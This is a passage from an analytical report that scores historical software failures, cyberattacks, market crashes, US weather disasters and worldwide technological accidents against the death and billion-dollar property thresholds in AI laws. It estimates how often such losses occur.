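This was a race condition, like the fault in the 2003 alarm software. A hospital physicist found it only after learning to type the entries very fast, according to SmartBear's *The Worst Computer Bugs in History*. The previous model, the Therac-20, had the same flaw, but separate hardware safety controls prevented it from harming anyone.

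*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known radiation overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. A timing error caused the two in Tyler, Texas. A different fault caused the last one, in Yakima, Washington, where a counter that could only reach 255 rolled over to zero and made the software skip a safety check. Three patients died of their overdoses and the other three were injured.

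Only 11 of these machines were in use, and each accident harmed one patient, so all the accidents together fall far short of fifty casualties. When a faulty machine treats one person at a time, the harm can cross the threshold only if many copies are in use or the fault lasts for many years. By then somebody has usually had a realistic chance to stop it, so the cases would count as separate incidents under the rule suggested for the 737 MAX.

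### Post Office Horizon: £1.67 billion in redress

Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu and its predecessor, recorded the transactions of British post offices from 1999. Because of bugs, it sometimes reported that cash was missing when it was not. In one case a screen froze while a branch was recording a transfer of £8,000, and each extra press of the Enter key recorded the transfer again, creating a false shortfall of £24,000. Post Office contracts made sub-postmasters, the people who ran branches, responsible for shortfalls. Many paid from their savings, and courts convicted others of theft or false accounting on evidence from Horizon.

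WhyMedia reports more than 900 wrongful prosecutions between 1999 and 2015. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024. The public inquiry found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

By July 31, 2026, the government and the Post Office had paid about £1,666 million ($2.2 billion) to over 13,300 people, according to *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026).

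| Scheme | Who it is for | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon Shortfall Scheme, with appeals | Sub-postmasters who covered false shortfalls | £1,043 million |
| Horizon Convictions Redress Scheme | People whose convictions Parliament overturned | £319 million |
| Group Litigation Order Scheme | People who sued the Post Office together and won in 2019 | £235 million |
| Overturned Convictions scheme, now closed | People whose convictions courts overturned | £68 million |

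Running the schemes had cost another £126.1 million in legal fees by the end of June, according to *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026).

Money that a sub-postmaster paid to settle a debt that never existed is plausibly lost property, like stolen money. But most of the redress is for other harm, such as lost earnings, distress and time in prison, and the shortfall scheme offers a flat £75,000 even to people who lost far less. For the lost money alone to reach a billion dollars, the average claimant would need to have paid about £56,000. Few shortfalls were that large, so Horizon probably misses the property threshold.

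The Horizon scandal fails the single-incident test more clearly. Several bugs caused the false shortfalls over more than 15 years, and sub-postmasters complained throughout. The casualty count would matter only if a court accepted the whole scandal as one incident and treated psychiatric illness as serious injury. The AI laws neither include psychiatric illness in that term nor exclude it.

### NotPetya, Bybit and Jaguar Land Rover

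The NotPetya attack gives a sense of how much harm software can do when it is designed to spread. On June 27, 2017, Russian military hackers hid malicious code in an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. The code copied itself between computers by exploiting a flaw in Windows and stealing passwords. It scrambled each machine's files and demanded a ransom, but paying could not restore them. Within hours it had reached multinational companies with offices in Ukraine.

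The usual estimate of the total cost, $10 billion, came from the White House. Tom Bossert, who had been President Trump's homeland security adviser, confirmed it to the magazine Wired, but the government never published its method. The losses that six large companies reported give a partial check:

| Company | Reported loss |
|---|---|
| Merck, drug maker | $870 million |
| FedEx, through its Dutch subsidiary TNT | $400 million |
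| Saint-Gobain, building materials | $384 million |
| Maersk, shipping | $300 million |
| Mondelez, food | $188 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser, consumer goods | $129 million |
| Total | About $2.3 billion |

The other $7.7 billion would have to come from thousands of smaller victims, many of them in Ukraine, whose losses nobody has publicly added up. The White House figure is therefore uncertain, but the reported losses alone exceed a billion dollars.

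Much of that money was lost sales, but NotPetya also destroyed data, and the AI laws cover intangible property. The best evidence of how a court might treat that loss is Merck's insurance claim. The malware damaged about 40,000 of the company's computers, and Merck claimed $1.4 billion under property policies that covered the corruption of data and software. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded acts of war. New Jersey courts ruled against them in 2022 and 2023, and the parties settled in 2024. Merck's claim included lost business, so it doesn't measure property damage alone. But NotPetya probably crosses the property threshold, because replacing machines and restoring data would need to make up only a tenth of the White House total.

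On February 21, 2025, hackers tampered with the software that the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit used to approve transfers. Staff approved a payment to the thieves while their screens showed a routine one. The thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether, and the FBI blamed North Korea. The loss was a single transfer of property from its owner, so Bybit is the clearest case in this section of a billion-dollar loss under the AI laws.

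The cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) cost more than the Bybit theft but damaged much less property. JLR shut down its computer systems on September 1, 2025, after hackers got in, and its British factories made no cars for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit that the British insurance industry set up to grade cyberattacks, estimated the cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. Its analysts modelled JLR's lost production, then added the losses of suppliers and dealers, more than 5,000 organisations in all. They attributed over half the cost to JLR.

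JLR's accounts broadly support the estimate. The company reported £196 million of direct costs from the attack for July to September 2025, and a loss before tax and exceptional items of £485 million, compared with a profit of £398 million a year earlier. American tariffs and the planned end of older Jaguar models explain some of that fall. Almost none of the cost was damage to property, because the factories, cars and parts were intact when production resumed.

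The same is largely true of accidental outages. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct loss to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

### Knight Capital: how old code came back to life

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On the morning of August 1, 2012, its software bought and sold billions of dollars of shares that nobody wanted. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, reconstructed the failure in an enforcement order, the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013):

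1. Knight's order router, a program called SMARS, split customers' large orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.
2. Power Peg relied on a counter to tell it when a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not check whether Power Peg still worked.
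3. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg.
4. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers and missed the last one. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check.
5. When the programme started on August 1, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and switched on Power Peg. Without its counter, it kept sending orders to the market long after it had filled the customers' orders.

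Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that morning with the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them before the market opened. Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not connected to the router, so the orders continued.

Engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, but this made it worse because the flag then switched on Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

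In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Closing these positions cost it $460 million, about 7% of their combined value. The firm needed a $400 million emergency investment within days and merged with a competitor the following year.

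Knight's loss was well below the billion-dollar threshold, and would be even at today's prices, at about $670 million. At the same percentage loss, its software would have had to build up positions of about $14.5 billion to lose a billion dollars, slightly more than twice its actual positions. Positions could have grown that large if the software had been shut down later or the broker had been larger.

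### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

The Flash Crash began with software that worked as its designers intended. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by two regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), an investment firm decided to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against falling share prices. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

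The firm's algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of that size had taken the firm more than five hours. Worries about Greek debt had already unsettled the market that afternoon. The times below come from the regulators' summary, reprinted in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

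| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The algorithm starts selling. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, are among the first buyers |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell some of what they bought, and the E-Mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders pass contracts back and forth, trading 27,000 while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The E-Mini falls another 1.7% |
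| 2:45:28 | The exchange halts E-Mini trading for five seconds, and prices begin to recover |
| About 2:45 | Many firms' automated systems stop trading individual shares, which leaves few buyers |
| By about 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The algorithm contributed to the spiral because it sold faster as trading volume rose, and volume was a poor measure of how many buyers were available. High-frequency traders raised volume by reselling contracts to one another, though few of them meant to keep what they bought. Meanwhile, some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000 because the only remaining offers were placeholder prices that firms never expected anyone to accept. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m.

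In the May 2010 flash crash, the Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing about $1 trillion of market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The index closed down 348 points.

### Did high-frequency traders cause it?

Researchers have disagreed about the role of high-frequency traders, and one team changed its emphasis over successive drafts. Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded in *The Flash Crash* that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. In a 2014 version, they wrote that the traders contributed by "demanding immediacy", that is, by trading ahead of slower participants. The abstract of the published version makes the narrower claim that the traders' behaviour did not change when prices fell.

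The team had records of every E-Mini trade from May 3 to May 6, including the buyer's and seller's accounts. They used the three days before the crash to identify high-frequency traders, then measured how these accounts' holdings moved with the price from second to second. The relationship was the same during the crash as before it. High-frequency traders and slower intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

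These findings are compatible because trading just ahead of price movements can do little harm on a calm day and still deepen a crash. However, the published study weakens the idea that the traders panicked or withdrew from the E-Mini.

Nanex, a market data company, disputed the official account of the large sale. It argued that the firm never placed orders that would trade immediately at the going price, which would make it a less likely cause. The economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that about half its orders did. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) supported the regulators in *The Flash Crash*, blaming nervous markets and the disruptive way the firm sold. The regulators' account of the E-Mini drew on an early version of the Kirilenko study, so the two are not independent.

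American prosecutors also suspected Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London. In 2015 they charged him with pushing prices in his favor by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. Aldrich and his co-authors thought it "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused the crash, according to FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to placing the false orders, but neither charge required proof that he had caused the crash.

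The selling algorithm is the strongest candidate for material contribution. It was plausibly a substantial factor even if the market was fragile and other traders made the fall steeper.

### What the equity exclusion leaves open

The trillion dollars does not count, because the AI laws exclude a fall in the value of equity. The California State Assembly analysis of the bill lists this among the exemptions that legislators added during drafting. Without it, an ordinary fall in the stock market could count as the harm required for a catastrophic risk. The exclusion applies whether or not prices recover, as they did within minutes in 2010.

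It is less clear what happens when somebody sells at the bottom and the loss becomes permanent. Between 2:40 and 3:00 on May 6, 2010, investors traded about $56 billion of shares. If sellers received on average 1.8% less than the price at 2:40, their shortfall came to a billion dollars:

$56 billion × 1.8% ≈ $1 billion

That average is plausible, since the main index fund fell more than 6% at its lowest. But the sellers lost money because their shares had fallen in price, which is a loss in the value of equity, and the buyers gained what the sellers lost. The Flash Crash is therefore best scored below the property threshold.

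Knight's loss is harder to classify. The company paid out cash on orders that nobody had meant to send, much as if it had lost the money to theft or a faulty bank transfer. But because it lost the cash by trading shares, a defendant could invoke the exclusion. That argument would not be available if the same fault occurred in a bond-trading system, since bonds are not equity. Knight's loss was below a billion dollars either way, but the classification could decide whether a larger broker's loss crossed the threshold.

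Cryptocurrencies are also outside the exclusion, because a bitcoin gives its owner no share in a company. On October 10, 2025, President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and crypto prices fell sharply. Many traders held perpetual futures, contracts for betting on a price with mostly borrowed exposure. A trader who puts down $1,000 to control $10,000 of bitcoin loses the whole deposit if the price falls 10%. The exchange automatically closes, or liquidates, the position before the losses exceed the deposit. Each forced sale can push the price lower and trigger more liquidations.

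When a liquidated trader's deposit does not cover the loss, some exchanges close winning traders' positions as a last resort. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) describes this as spreading the losses among the winners. Published figures for the crash measure different stages of this process.

| Figure | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Positions that exchanges closed by force within a day | Over $19 billion | The full size of the bets |
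| Winning positions closed on the exchange Hyperliquid | $2.05 billion | The size of profitable bets cut short |
| Traders' own money lost on Hyperliquid | Over $1.2 billion | Deposits and earlier gains |
| Compensation from the exchange Binance | $283 million, then $300 million more | Payments to liquidated customers |

The first figure comes from *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026), the second from *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026), the third from the news aggregator Crypto News Navigator, and the last from Bloomberg Government's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025).

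A law firm's blog post, SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds*, calls the event "approximately $19.3 billion in value destroyed". That treats the size of the bets as the loss. Traders lost roughly the size of their bets divided by their leverage, the ratio of bet to deposit:

- leverage of 10: $19 billion ÷ 10 = $1.9 billion
- leverage of 20: $19 billion ÷ 20 = $0.95 billion

The Hyperliquid figures suggest a loss nearer the top of that range. The data site CoinGlass put liquidations there at about $10.3 billion, so $1.2 billion is about 12% of the positions closed. The same share of $19 billion would be about $2.2 billion, though CoinGlass's figure is weak evidence.

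This money arguably counts, because deposits are property, the exchanges took them without asking again, and the owners never got most of them back. Other traders' gains don't cancel the loss, since a thief also gains what the victim loses. A stronger objection is that the traders had agreed to the rules. They had bought contracts that would pay if the price rose and cost them their deposit if it fell, and the contracts worked as agreed. If such losses counted, busy futures markets would probably produce a billion-dollar "loss of property" on many ordinary days.

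One workable test is whether the owner had accepted the risk that caused the loss. By that test, the theft from Bybit counts, as would a Knight-style loss from unwanted orders in anything other than shares, but a losing bet does not. Losses from a malfunction count too, since nobody agrees to trade on a broken exchange. Binance acknowledged "technical issues" during the crash, and some tokens traded there far below their prices elsewhere. The dollar-linked token USDe fell to $0.65 on Binance, according to CoinGecko, which cut the value of the deposits of anyone using it as collateral. Binance's two payments total $583 million, and the second was partly goodwill, so the part of the crash losses that looks like lost property is probably below a billion dollars.

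### The cases scored

Each score covers the whole event, although Therac-25 and Horizon were not single incidents. Falls in share prices do not enter any column.

| Case | Death line | Casualty line | Property line | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, 1985–1987 | No (3) | No (6 at most) | No | No |
| Ariane 5, 1996 | No (0) | No | No at the time; open at today's prices | No at the time; open at today's prices |
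| Post Office Horizon, 1999–2015 | No (13 possible suicides) | Only if psychiatric illness counts | Probably not | Yes (over $2.2 billion) |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | No | No | No | No |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | No | No | No ($0.46 billion at most) | No |
| NotPetya, 2017 | No | No | Probably | Yes (up to $10 billion) |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | No | No | Probably not | Yes ($5.4 billion) |
| Bybit, 2025 | No | No | Yes ($1.5 billion) | Yes |
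| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | No | No | No | Yes (about $2.5 billion) |
| Crypto liquidations, 2025 | No | No | Probably not; yes if losing bets count | Probably (about $2 billion) |

The two cases most likely to cross the property threshold were both deliberate attacks. Among accidental faults, the Ariane 5 failure comes closest because the software controlled a single object worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Most software controls nothing that valuable, and its failures usually stop people from working for a few days without damaging their property.

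## How often natural disasters cost a billion dollars in the United States

Storms, floods and droughts damage property over a much wider area than an explosion or a software fault, so they reach a billion dollars far more often. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration listed 403 weather and climate disasters from 1980 to 2024 that each cost at least a billion dollars at 2024 prices. Together they cost more than $2.9 trillion. The number per year rose about sevenfold over that period, and researchers disagree about how much of the rise reflects worse weather.

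### How NOAA built the list

Neal Lott and Tom Ross, meteorologists at a NOAA data centre in North Carolina, started the list of billion-dollar disasters in the early 1990s by searching government reports and phoning insurance companies. Stevens reports in *The real reason billion-dollar disasters like Hurricane Helene are growing more common* that Lott said they did not have climate change in mind. NOAA did not adjust the losses for inflation until 2011, after critics called the list misleading.

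Climate Central's *U.S. Billion-Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters* describes the method, which has four main steps:

1. Collect insurers' payments for the event, along with records from federal and state agencies.
2. Scale up the insured losses to include uninsured property.
3. Add public costs, such as damage to roads and the cost of fighting wildfires.
4. Restate the total at current consumer prices and list the event if it comes to at least a billion dollars.

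In its simplest form, the second step is a division:

total loss ≈ insured loss ÷ share of property that is insured

If insurers pay $600 million after a hailstorm in an area where they cover 75% of the property, the estimated total loss is $800 million. NOAA used separate insured shares for homes, vehicles, crops, floods and businesses. A 2012 review found that this method had probably understated losses by 10% to 15% on average, and NOAA then revised its estimate for every event.

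NOAA's total is broader than property damage under the AI laws.

| Part of the cost | In NOAA's total | Property damage on the natural reading of the AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and their contents, vehicles, boats | Yes | Yes |
| Roads, bridges, levees, power lines | Yes | Yes |
| Crops, livestock, timber | Yes | Mostly |
| Interrupted business, temporary housing | Yes | Probably not |
| Fighting wildfires | Yes | No |
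| Medical care, lost lives, harm to nature, supply chains | No | Mostly not |

For 2023, NOAA's estimates were lower than those of reinsurers and brokers for 12 of the 28 events and within their range for the other 16, so they do not look exaggerated by the insurance industry's standards.

### Events per decade

The table adds up the yearly figures in Climate Central's *Time Series*. "Severe storms" are thunderstorms that bring tornadoes, hail or damaging wind.

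| Period | Events | Events per year | Severe storms per year | Total cost at 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 33 | 3.3 | 0.8 | $232 billion |
| 1990s | 57 | 5.7 | 1.6 | $355 billion |
| 2000s | 67 | 6.7 | 3.0 | $658 billion |
| 2010s | 131 | 13.1 | 7.8 | $1,051 billion |
| 2020–2024 | 115 | 23.0 | 14.2 | $790 billion |
| All 45 years | 403 | 9.0 | 4.5 | $3,086 billion |

Billion-dollar weather disasters were already common in the 1980s. They averaged 3.3 a year, which implies a 96% chance of at least one in any given year. 1987 is the only year on the list without any.

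Severe storms account for about two-thirds of the increase in billion-dollar disasters since the 1980s. They cost $2.6 billion on average, compared with $23.8 billion for hurricanes and tropical storms, according to Climate Central's *Summary Statistics*. Many severe storms cost close to a billion dollars, so a modest change in prices or in the amount of property at risk can determine whether they reach the threshold.

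### The closure and the count since

In May 2025, NOAA announced that it would not update its list of billion-dollar disasters beyond 2024, citing "evolving priorities, statutory mandates, and staffing changes", according to WHIO's *The US experienced nearly two dozen billion-dollar weather and climate disasters* (2026). Climate Central, a non-profit climate research group, then hired Adam Smith, the scientist who had led the project at NOAA, and relaunched the database in October 2025. Freedman (2026), in *Private sector revives the climate disaster database Trump tried to squash*, reports that the group uses effectively the same method as NOAA.

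Climate Central counted 23 billion-dollar disasters in 2025, the third-highest total at the time, with a combined cost of $115 billion. The Los Angeles wildfires accounted for $61.2 billion. The other disasters were 21 severe storms and a drought. No hurricane made landfall in the United States that year.

For 2026, the time series shows 21 events by September, with a provisional cost of $50.3 billion. Fourteen were severe storms.

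In November 2026, Climate Central began counting large wildfires individually instead of combining each year's fires into one event. This replaced 25 yearly entries with 31 individual fires and raised the total number of billion-dollar disasters since 1980 from 447 to 453. *Billion-Dollar U.S. Wildfires* reports that the count for 2020 rose from 22 to 27 because six fires that year each cost at least a billion dollars. The count for 2024 fell from 27 to 26 because none of that year's fires reached a billion dollars alone.

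The combined cost of the wildfires on the list fell from $221 billion to about $186 billion under the new method because smaller fires dropped out, according to Claims Journal's *Wildfires Causing $1 Billion in Damage Have Jumped in Frequency* (2026). This method is closer to the AI laws' single-incident requirement. Other entries are still broad. One $6.8 billion entry for April 2026 covers a week of severe storms across the central and southern states.

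### The same storm in 1985 and 2025

Climate Central's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that older events join the list of billion-dollar disasters when their inflation-adjusted cost passes $1 billion. American consumer prices roughly tripled between 1985 and 2025, so a storm that cost $400 million in 1985 now belongs on the list.

Adjusting for consumer prices does not make disasters from different years fully comparable. Suppose a hailstorm damages 20,000 houses in 1985 and an identical storm follows the same path in 2025. The second storm damages 30,000 houses because the suburbs have grown. Repairs also cost more, partly because the houses are bigger and partly because building costs have risen faster than other prices.

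| | 1985 storm | 2025 storm |
|---|---|---|
| Houses damaged | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Average repair, in the money of the time | $10,000 | $45,000 |
| Loss in the money of the time | $200 million | $1.35 billion |
| Loss at 2025 consumer prices | $600 million | $1.35 billion |
| On the list? | No | Yes |

The weather was the same, but only the 2025 storm counts. A normalised loss removes this difference by restating the earlier loss for today's population and wealth as well as today's prices:

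normalised loss = loss then × price change × change in real wealth per person × population change

For the 1985 storm, this gives $200 million × 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 = $1.35 billion, the same as for the 2025 storm. In this example, the larger repair bill represents wealth per person, and the number of houses represents population.

Normalised losses are better for judging whether storms have become more destructive, while the unnormalised count is better for judging how often the country now suffers a billion-dollar loss.

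### Why has the count risen?

NOAA attributed the rise to three causes: more property stands in the way of storms, much of it is vulnerable to damage, and climate change has made some kinds of extreme weather more frequent. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that NOAA never showed that climate change was a cause. In *Scientific integrity and U.S. “Billion Dollar Disasters”* (2024), he called the agency's claims about the list flawed and misleading.

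AEI's *billion dollar disasters on steroids*, also by Pielke, finds that because of inflation alone, 55 of the 91 events it examines would not have met a billion-dollar threshold in the 1980s or 1990s. Pielke estimates that raising the threshold in line with prices would cut the trend by about half. He also objects that NOAA's price adjustment raised recent losses by more than older ones.

NOAA adds older events to its list when inflation lifts their cost over a billion dollars. This adjustment works only if the early records include the smaller storms, and they probably miss many. NOAA listed 323 events from 1980 to 2021 at 2021 prices, and Climate Central's time series lists 330 for the same years at 2026 prices. Prices rose by about a fifth between the two versions, but the list grew by only seven events.

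A simple model suggests how many should have joined. Losses from many kinds of disaster roughly follow a power law:

number of events above the line ∝ (value of property at risk ÷ line)^a

An average cost of $2.6 billion for severe storms implies that the exponent *a* is about 1.6. Doubling the property at risk, or halving the real value of the billion-dollar threshold, then triples the number of storms above it. A fall of about a fifth in the value of the dollar should have added around fifty severe storms. The model is crude, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the early counts are too low.

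**Growth in property.** The US economy grew by a factor of about 2.2 between the 1980s and 2020–2024, after adjusting for consumer prices. If the property at risk from severe storms had grown at the same pace, the model predicts that billion-dollar severe storms would have increased from 0.8 to about three a year, but the list has 14. Missing early storms explain some of the gap. Faster growth in storm-prone suburbs and rising repair costs could explain more, so the gap does not measure the effect of climate change.

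The evidence that climate change contributes to billion-dollar disasters differs by type of disaster. Climate Central names drought, longer wildfire seasons in the West, heavy rain in the East and higher storm surges as the main ways climate affects the list of these disasters. It does not include tornadoes or hail, although severe storms account for most of the rise. Grist's *In 2025, the US suffered a billion-dollar disaster every 10 days* (2026) called climate change the "clear signal" in that year's figures, but 21 of the 23 events were severe storms, so the count only weakly supports that claim.

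Five wildfires cost at least a billion dollars each in the 20 years before 2007, and 26 did from 2007 to 2026. Their combined cost rose from $15.6 billion to $170 billion. Smith, who led the analysis, attributes the increase to both climate change and development in fire-prone areas, but the figures alone don't show how much each contributed.

Pielke also found that the average loss per disaster had fallen by about 80% since 1980 as a share of GDP. Fix (2025) objects in *Roger Pielke Jr.'s Appallingly Bad Analysis of Billion Dollar Disasters* that the billion-dollar threshold biases this comparison. As the economy grows, a billion dollars becomes a smaller share of it, so the list includes disasters that are smaller relative to the economy. This lowers the average even if storms have not become less destructive.

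Total losses are much less affected by this problem, because small events add little to them. The events on the list cost about 0.2% of GDP a year in the 1980s and 0.5% in 2020–2024. This is evidence that losses have grown faster than the economy, though missing early events account for a little of the increase. It does not show how much climate contributed, because property on coasts and in other exposed places may also have grown faster than the economy.

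Studies of hurricanes alone have also reached different conclusions. In 2018, a team that included Pielke normalised US hurricane losses since 1900 and found no upward trend, which matched the record of hurricane landfalls. In 2019, a Danish-led team instead compared each storm's damage with the wealth of the area around its landfall, and found that the most damaging hurricanes had become more frequent.

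Pielke's criticism of the count is therefore largely right. The number of billion-dollar events is a poor measure of changes in the weather, because much of its rise comes from changes in prices, property and record-keeping. Climate change may still have contributed to the rise, and his figure for losses per disaster is not good evidence against that.

A list that included less costly disasters would help settle how many early storms are missing. NOAA was already developing a method for events that cost as little as $100 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding NOAA's "Billion-Dollar Disasters"* (2025). Climate Central has continued that work and plans to add individual wildfires that cost as little as $100 million in 2027.

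### What the list can be compared with

The list shows that losses of this size are routine in a large, rich country, but it does not measure how often technology causes them. Most entries involve no technological failure, though a few do, including Winter Storm Uri and the Camp and Lahaina fires.

The count also overstates how many events would meet the property threshold in the AI laws, because it includes lost business and firefighting and often groups many storms into one event. The list averaged 20 events a year from 2016 to 2025. If only a quarter of them caused more than a billion dollars of property damage in a single incident, that would still be five a year, and the chance of at least one in any year would exceed 99%.

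Few of these events cross the fifty-death threshold. Climate Central's *Mid-2026 Update* (2026) lists 12 events that killed 183 people in the first half of the year, 171 of them in one winter storm. The other 11 events each cost at least a billion dollars but killed only 12 people in total.

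## How often technological disasters kill more than fifty people or destroy a billion dollars of property

About 20 technological disasters a year worldwide kill more than fifty people, while fewer than one a year destroys more than a billion dollars of property. Weather disasters in the United States, by contrast, often cost a billion dollars but seldom kill more than fifty people. No organisation appears to publish a yearly count of technological disasters for either threshold, so both rates come from lists that researchers and insurers compiled for other purposes.

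### Two lists of disasters

EM-DAT is a disaster database that UCLouvain, a Belgian university, has run since 1988. Swiss Re counts "man-made disasters" every year for the insurance industry. The table compares the rules in EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria* with those in Swiss Re Institute's *Natural catastrophes in 2025* (2026). A disaster needs to meet only one of a list's criteria to be included in it.

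| | EM-DAT | Swiss Re |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, including missing people | 10 | 20 |
| Other people harmed | 100 injured, homeless or otherwise affected | 50 injured or 2,000 homeless |
| Money | None | $136.3 million in total losses, or a lower insured loss |
| Other | An emergency declaration or a call for international help | None |
| Deliberate acts | Left out | Terrorism counts, war does not |

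EM-DAT sorts technological disasters into transport, industrial and miscellaneous accidents. Transport accidents include those by air, rail, road and water, while industrial accidents happen at places such as factories. EM-DAT's *Complex and Technological Hazards* defines miscellaneous accidents as those outside industry and transport, for example in houses. The Bhopal gas leak would be industrial and the Grenfell Tower fire miscellaneous.

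PreventionWeb's *EM-DAT and quantitative analysis* criticises the entry thresholds of 10 deaths and 100 people affected as arbitrary. A village of 90 people could lose nine to lightning without appearing in the database. That matters for research on small disasters, but a disaster with more than fifty deaths easily meets both lists' criteria, so if one is missing, the cause is poor reporting.

### Sixteen disasters in 2025

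At least 16 accidents killed more than fifty people each in 2025. The table leaves out attacks, military flights and migrant boat sinkings, which often have no reliable death toll.

| Kind | Disasters and approximate deaths |
|---|---|
| Buildings (6) | Nightclub roof collapse, Santo Domingo (236); Wang Fuk Court fire, Hong Kong (168); hotel fire, Kartalkaya, Turkey (78); school collapse, Sidoarjo, Indonesia (over 60); nightclub fire, Kočani (63); shopping centre fire, Kut, Iraq (over 60) |
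| Boats (3) | Three river boats in the Democratic Republic of Congo (148, 107 and 86) |
| Road vehicles (3) | Fuel tanker explosion, Suleja, Nigeria (98); bus crash, Herat, Afghanistan (79); bus crash, Guatemala City (55) |
| Aircraft (2) | Air India 171 (260); PSA 5342 (67) |
| Factories and ports (2) | Port explosion, Bandar Abbas (57); Sigachi plant, India (54) |
| Mines (0) | The collapse of a gold mine in Mali came close (48) |

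Half of these were transport accidents. *Sudden deaths due to accidental leakage of Lindane from a storage tank*, a study of a chemical leak in India, cites figures that put the share at 70% for technological disasters of all sizes. The share is lower here partly because a full bus carries about fifty people. Bus crashes are common, but one can kill more than fifty only if the bus is overcrowded or hits another vehicle. Buildings hold far more people, and building disasters account for six of the sixteen. One year is too short to give reliable shares, and in the early 2000s Chinese coal mine accidents would have made up many of the entries in the table.

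Swiss Re counted 90 man-made disasters in 2025, with 2,504 people dead or missing. The sixteen in the table killed about 1,700. If Swiss Re included all of them, about 800 deaths remain, enough for at most 16 more disasters above the fifty-death threshold, and only if every other disaster on its list killed nobody. The number above the threshold in 2025 was therefore between 16 and about 32, and probably much closer to 16.

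### F–N curves

Engineers who study large accidents often draw an F–N curve, which plots how many events a year (F) kill at least a given number of people (N). The curve always falls, because every event with at least 50 deaths also has at least 10. When both axes are logarithmic, the curve for many kinds of accident is close to a straight line. This is a power law, like the one for weather losses, and its slope, *a*, converts the frequency at one size to the frequency at another:

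frequency above 50 = frequency above 10 × (10/50)^a

If *a* is 1, disasters with at least 50 deaths happen a fifth as often as those with at least 10. If *a* is 2, they happen one twenty-fifth as often.

EM-DAT listed roughly 200 technological disasters a year in the 2010s. For the slope, one published figure comes from *Heavy-tailed distributions in fatal traffic accidents* (2009), which simulated plane crashes by assuming that each kills a random number of people between one and the aircraft's capacity. The simulated tolls followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.2. Used as the slope of the F–N curve, it gives:

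200 × (10/50)^1.2 ≈ 29 a year

This figure depends on whether the power-law exponent describes the number of crashes with at least N deaths or the number with exactly N. If it describes the latter, the slope of the F–N curve is one lower, at 0.2, and the formula gives 145 disasters a year. That rate is impossible, because these disasters alone would have killed more than 7,000 people a year. The World Health Organization's estimate, cited in the Indian study, is 65,000 deaths from all technological disasters from 2009 to 2018, or 6,500 a year. A slope from aircraft may also not suit buses and boats.

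The WHO figure also allows a better estimate of the slope. It works out at 6,500 deaths a year, or 32.5 for each of EM-DAT's 200 disasters. For a power law that starts at 10 deaths:

average deaths = 10 × a ÷ (a − 1)

An average of 32.5 gives a slope of about 1.44, and therefore:

200 × (10/50)^1.44 ≈ 20 a year

Some of the 200 disasters killed fewer than ten people and entered the database because of injuries. If only 150 killed ten or more, the slope falls to 1.3 and the result is still about 19.

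The same slope predicts how deaths should divide between large and small disasters. Of all deaths in disasters that kill at least 20 people, the share in those that kill at least 50 should be:

(20/50)^(1.44 − 1) ≈ 67%

The sixteen disasters of 2025 account for 67% of Swiss Re's total for that year. Such a close match is partly luck, but it suggests that the table is missing few disasters above the threshold.

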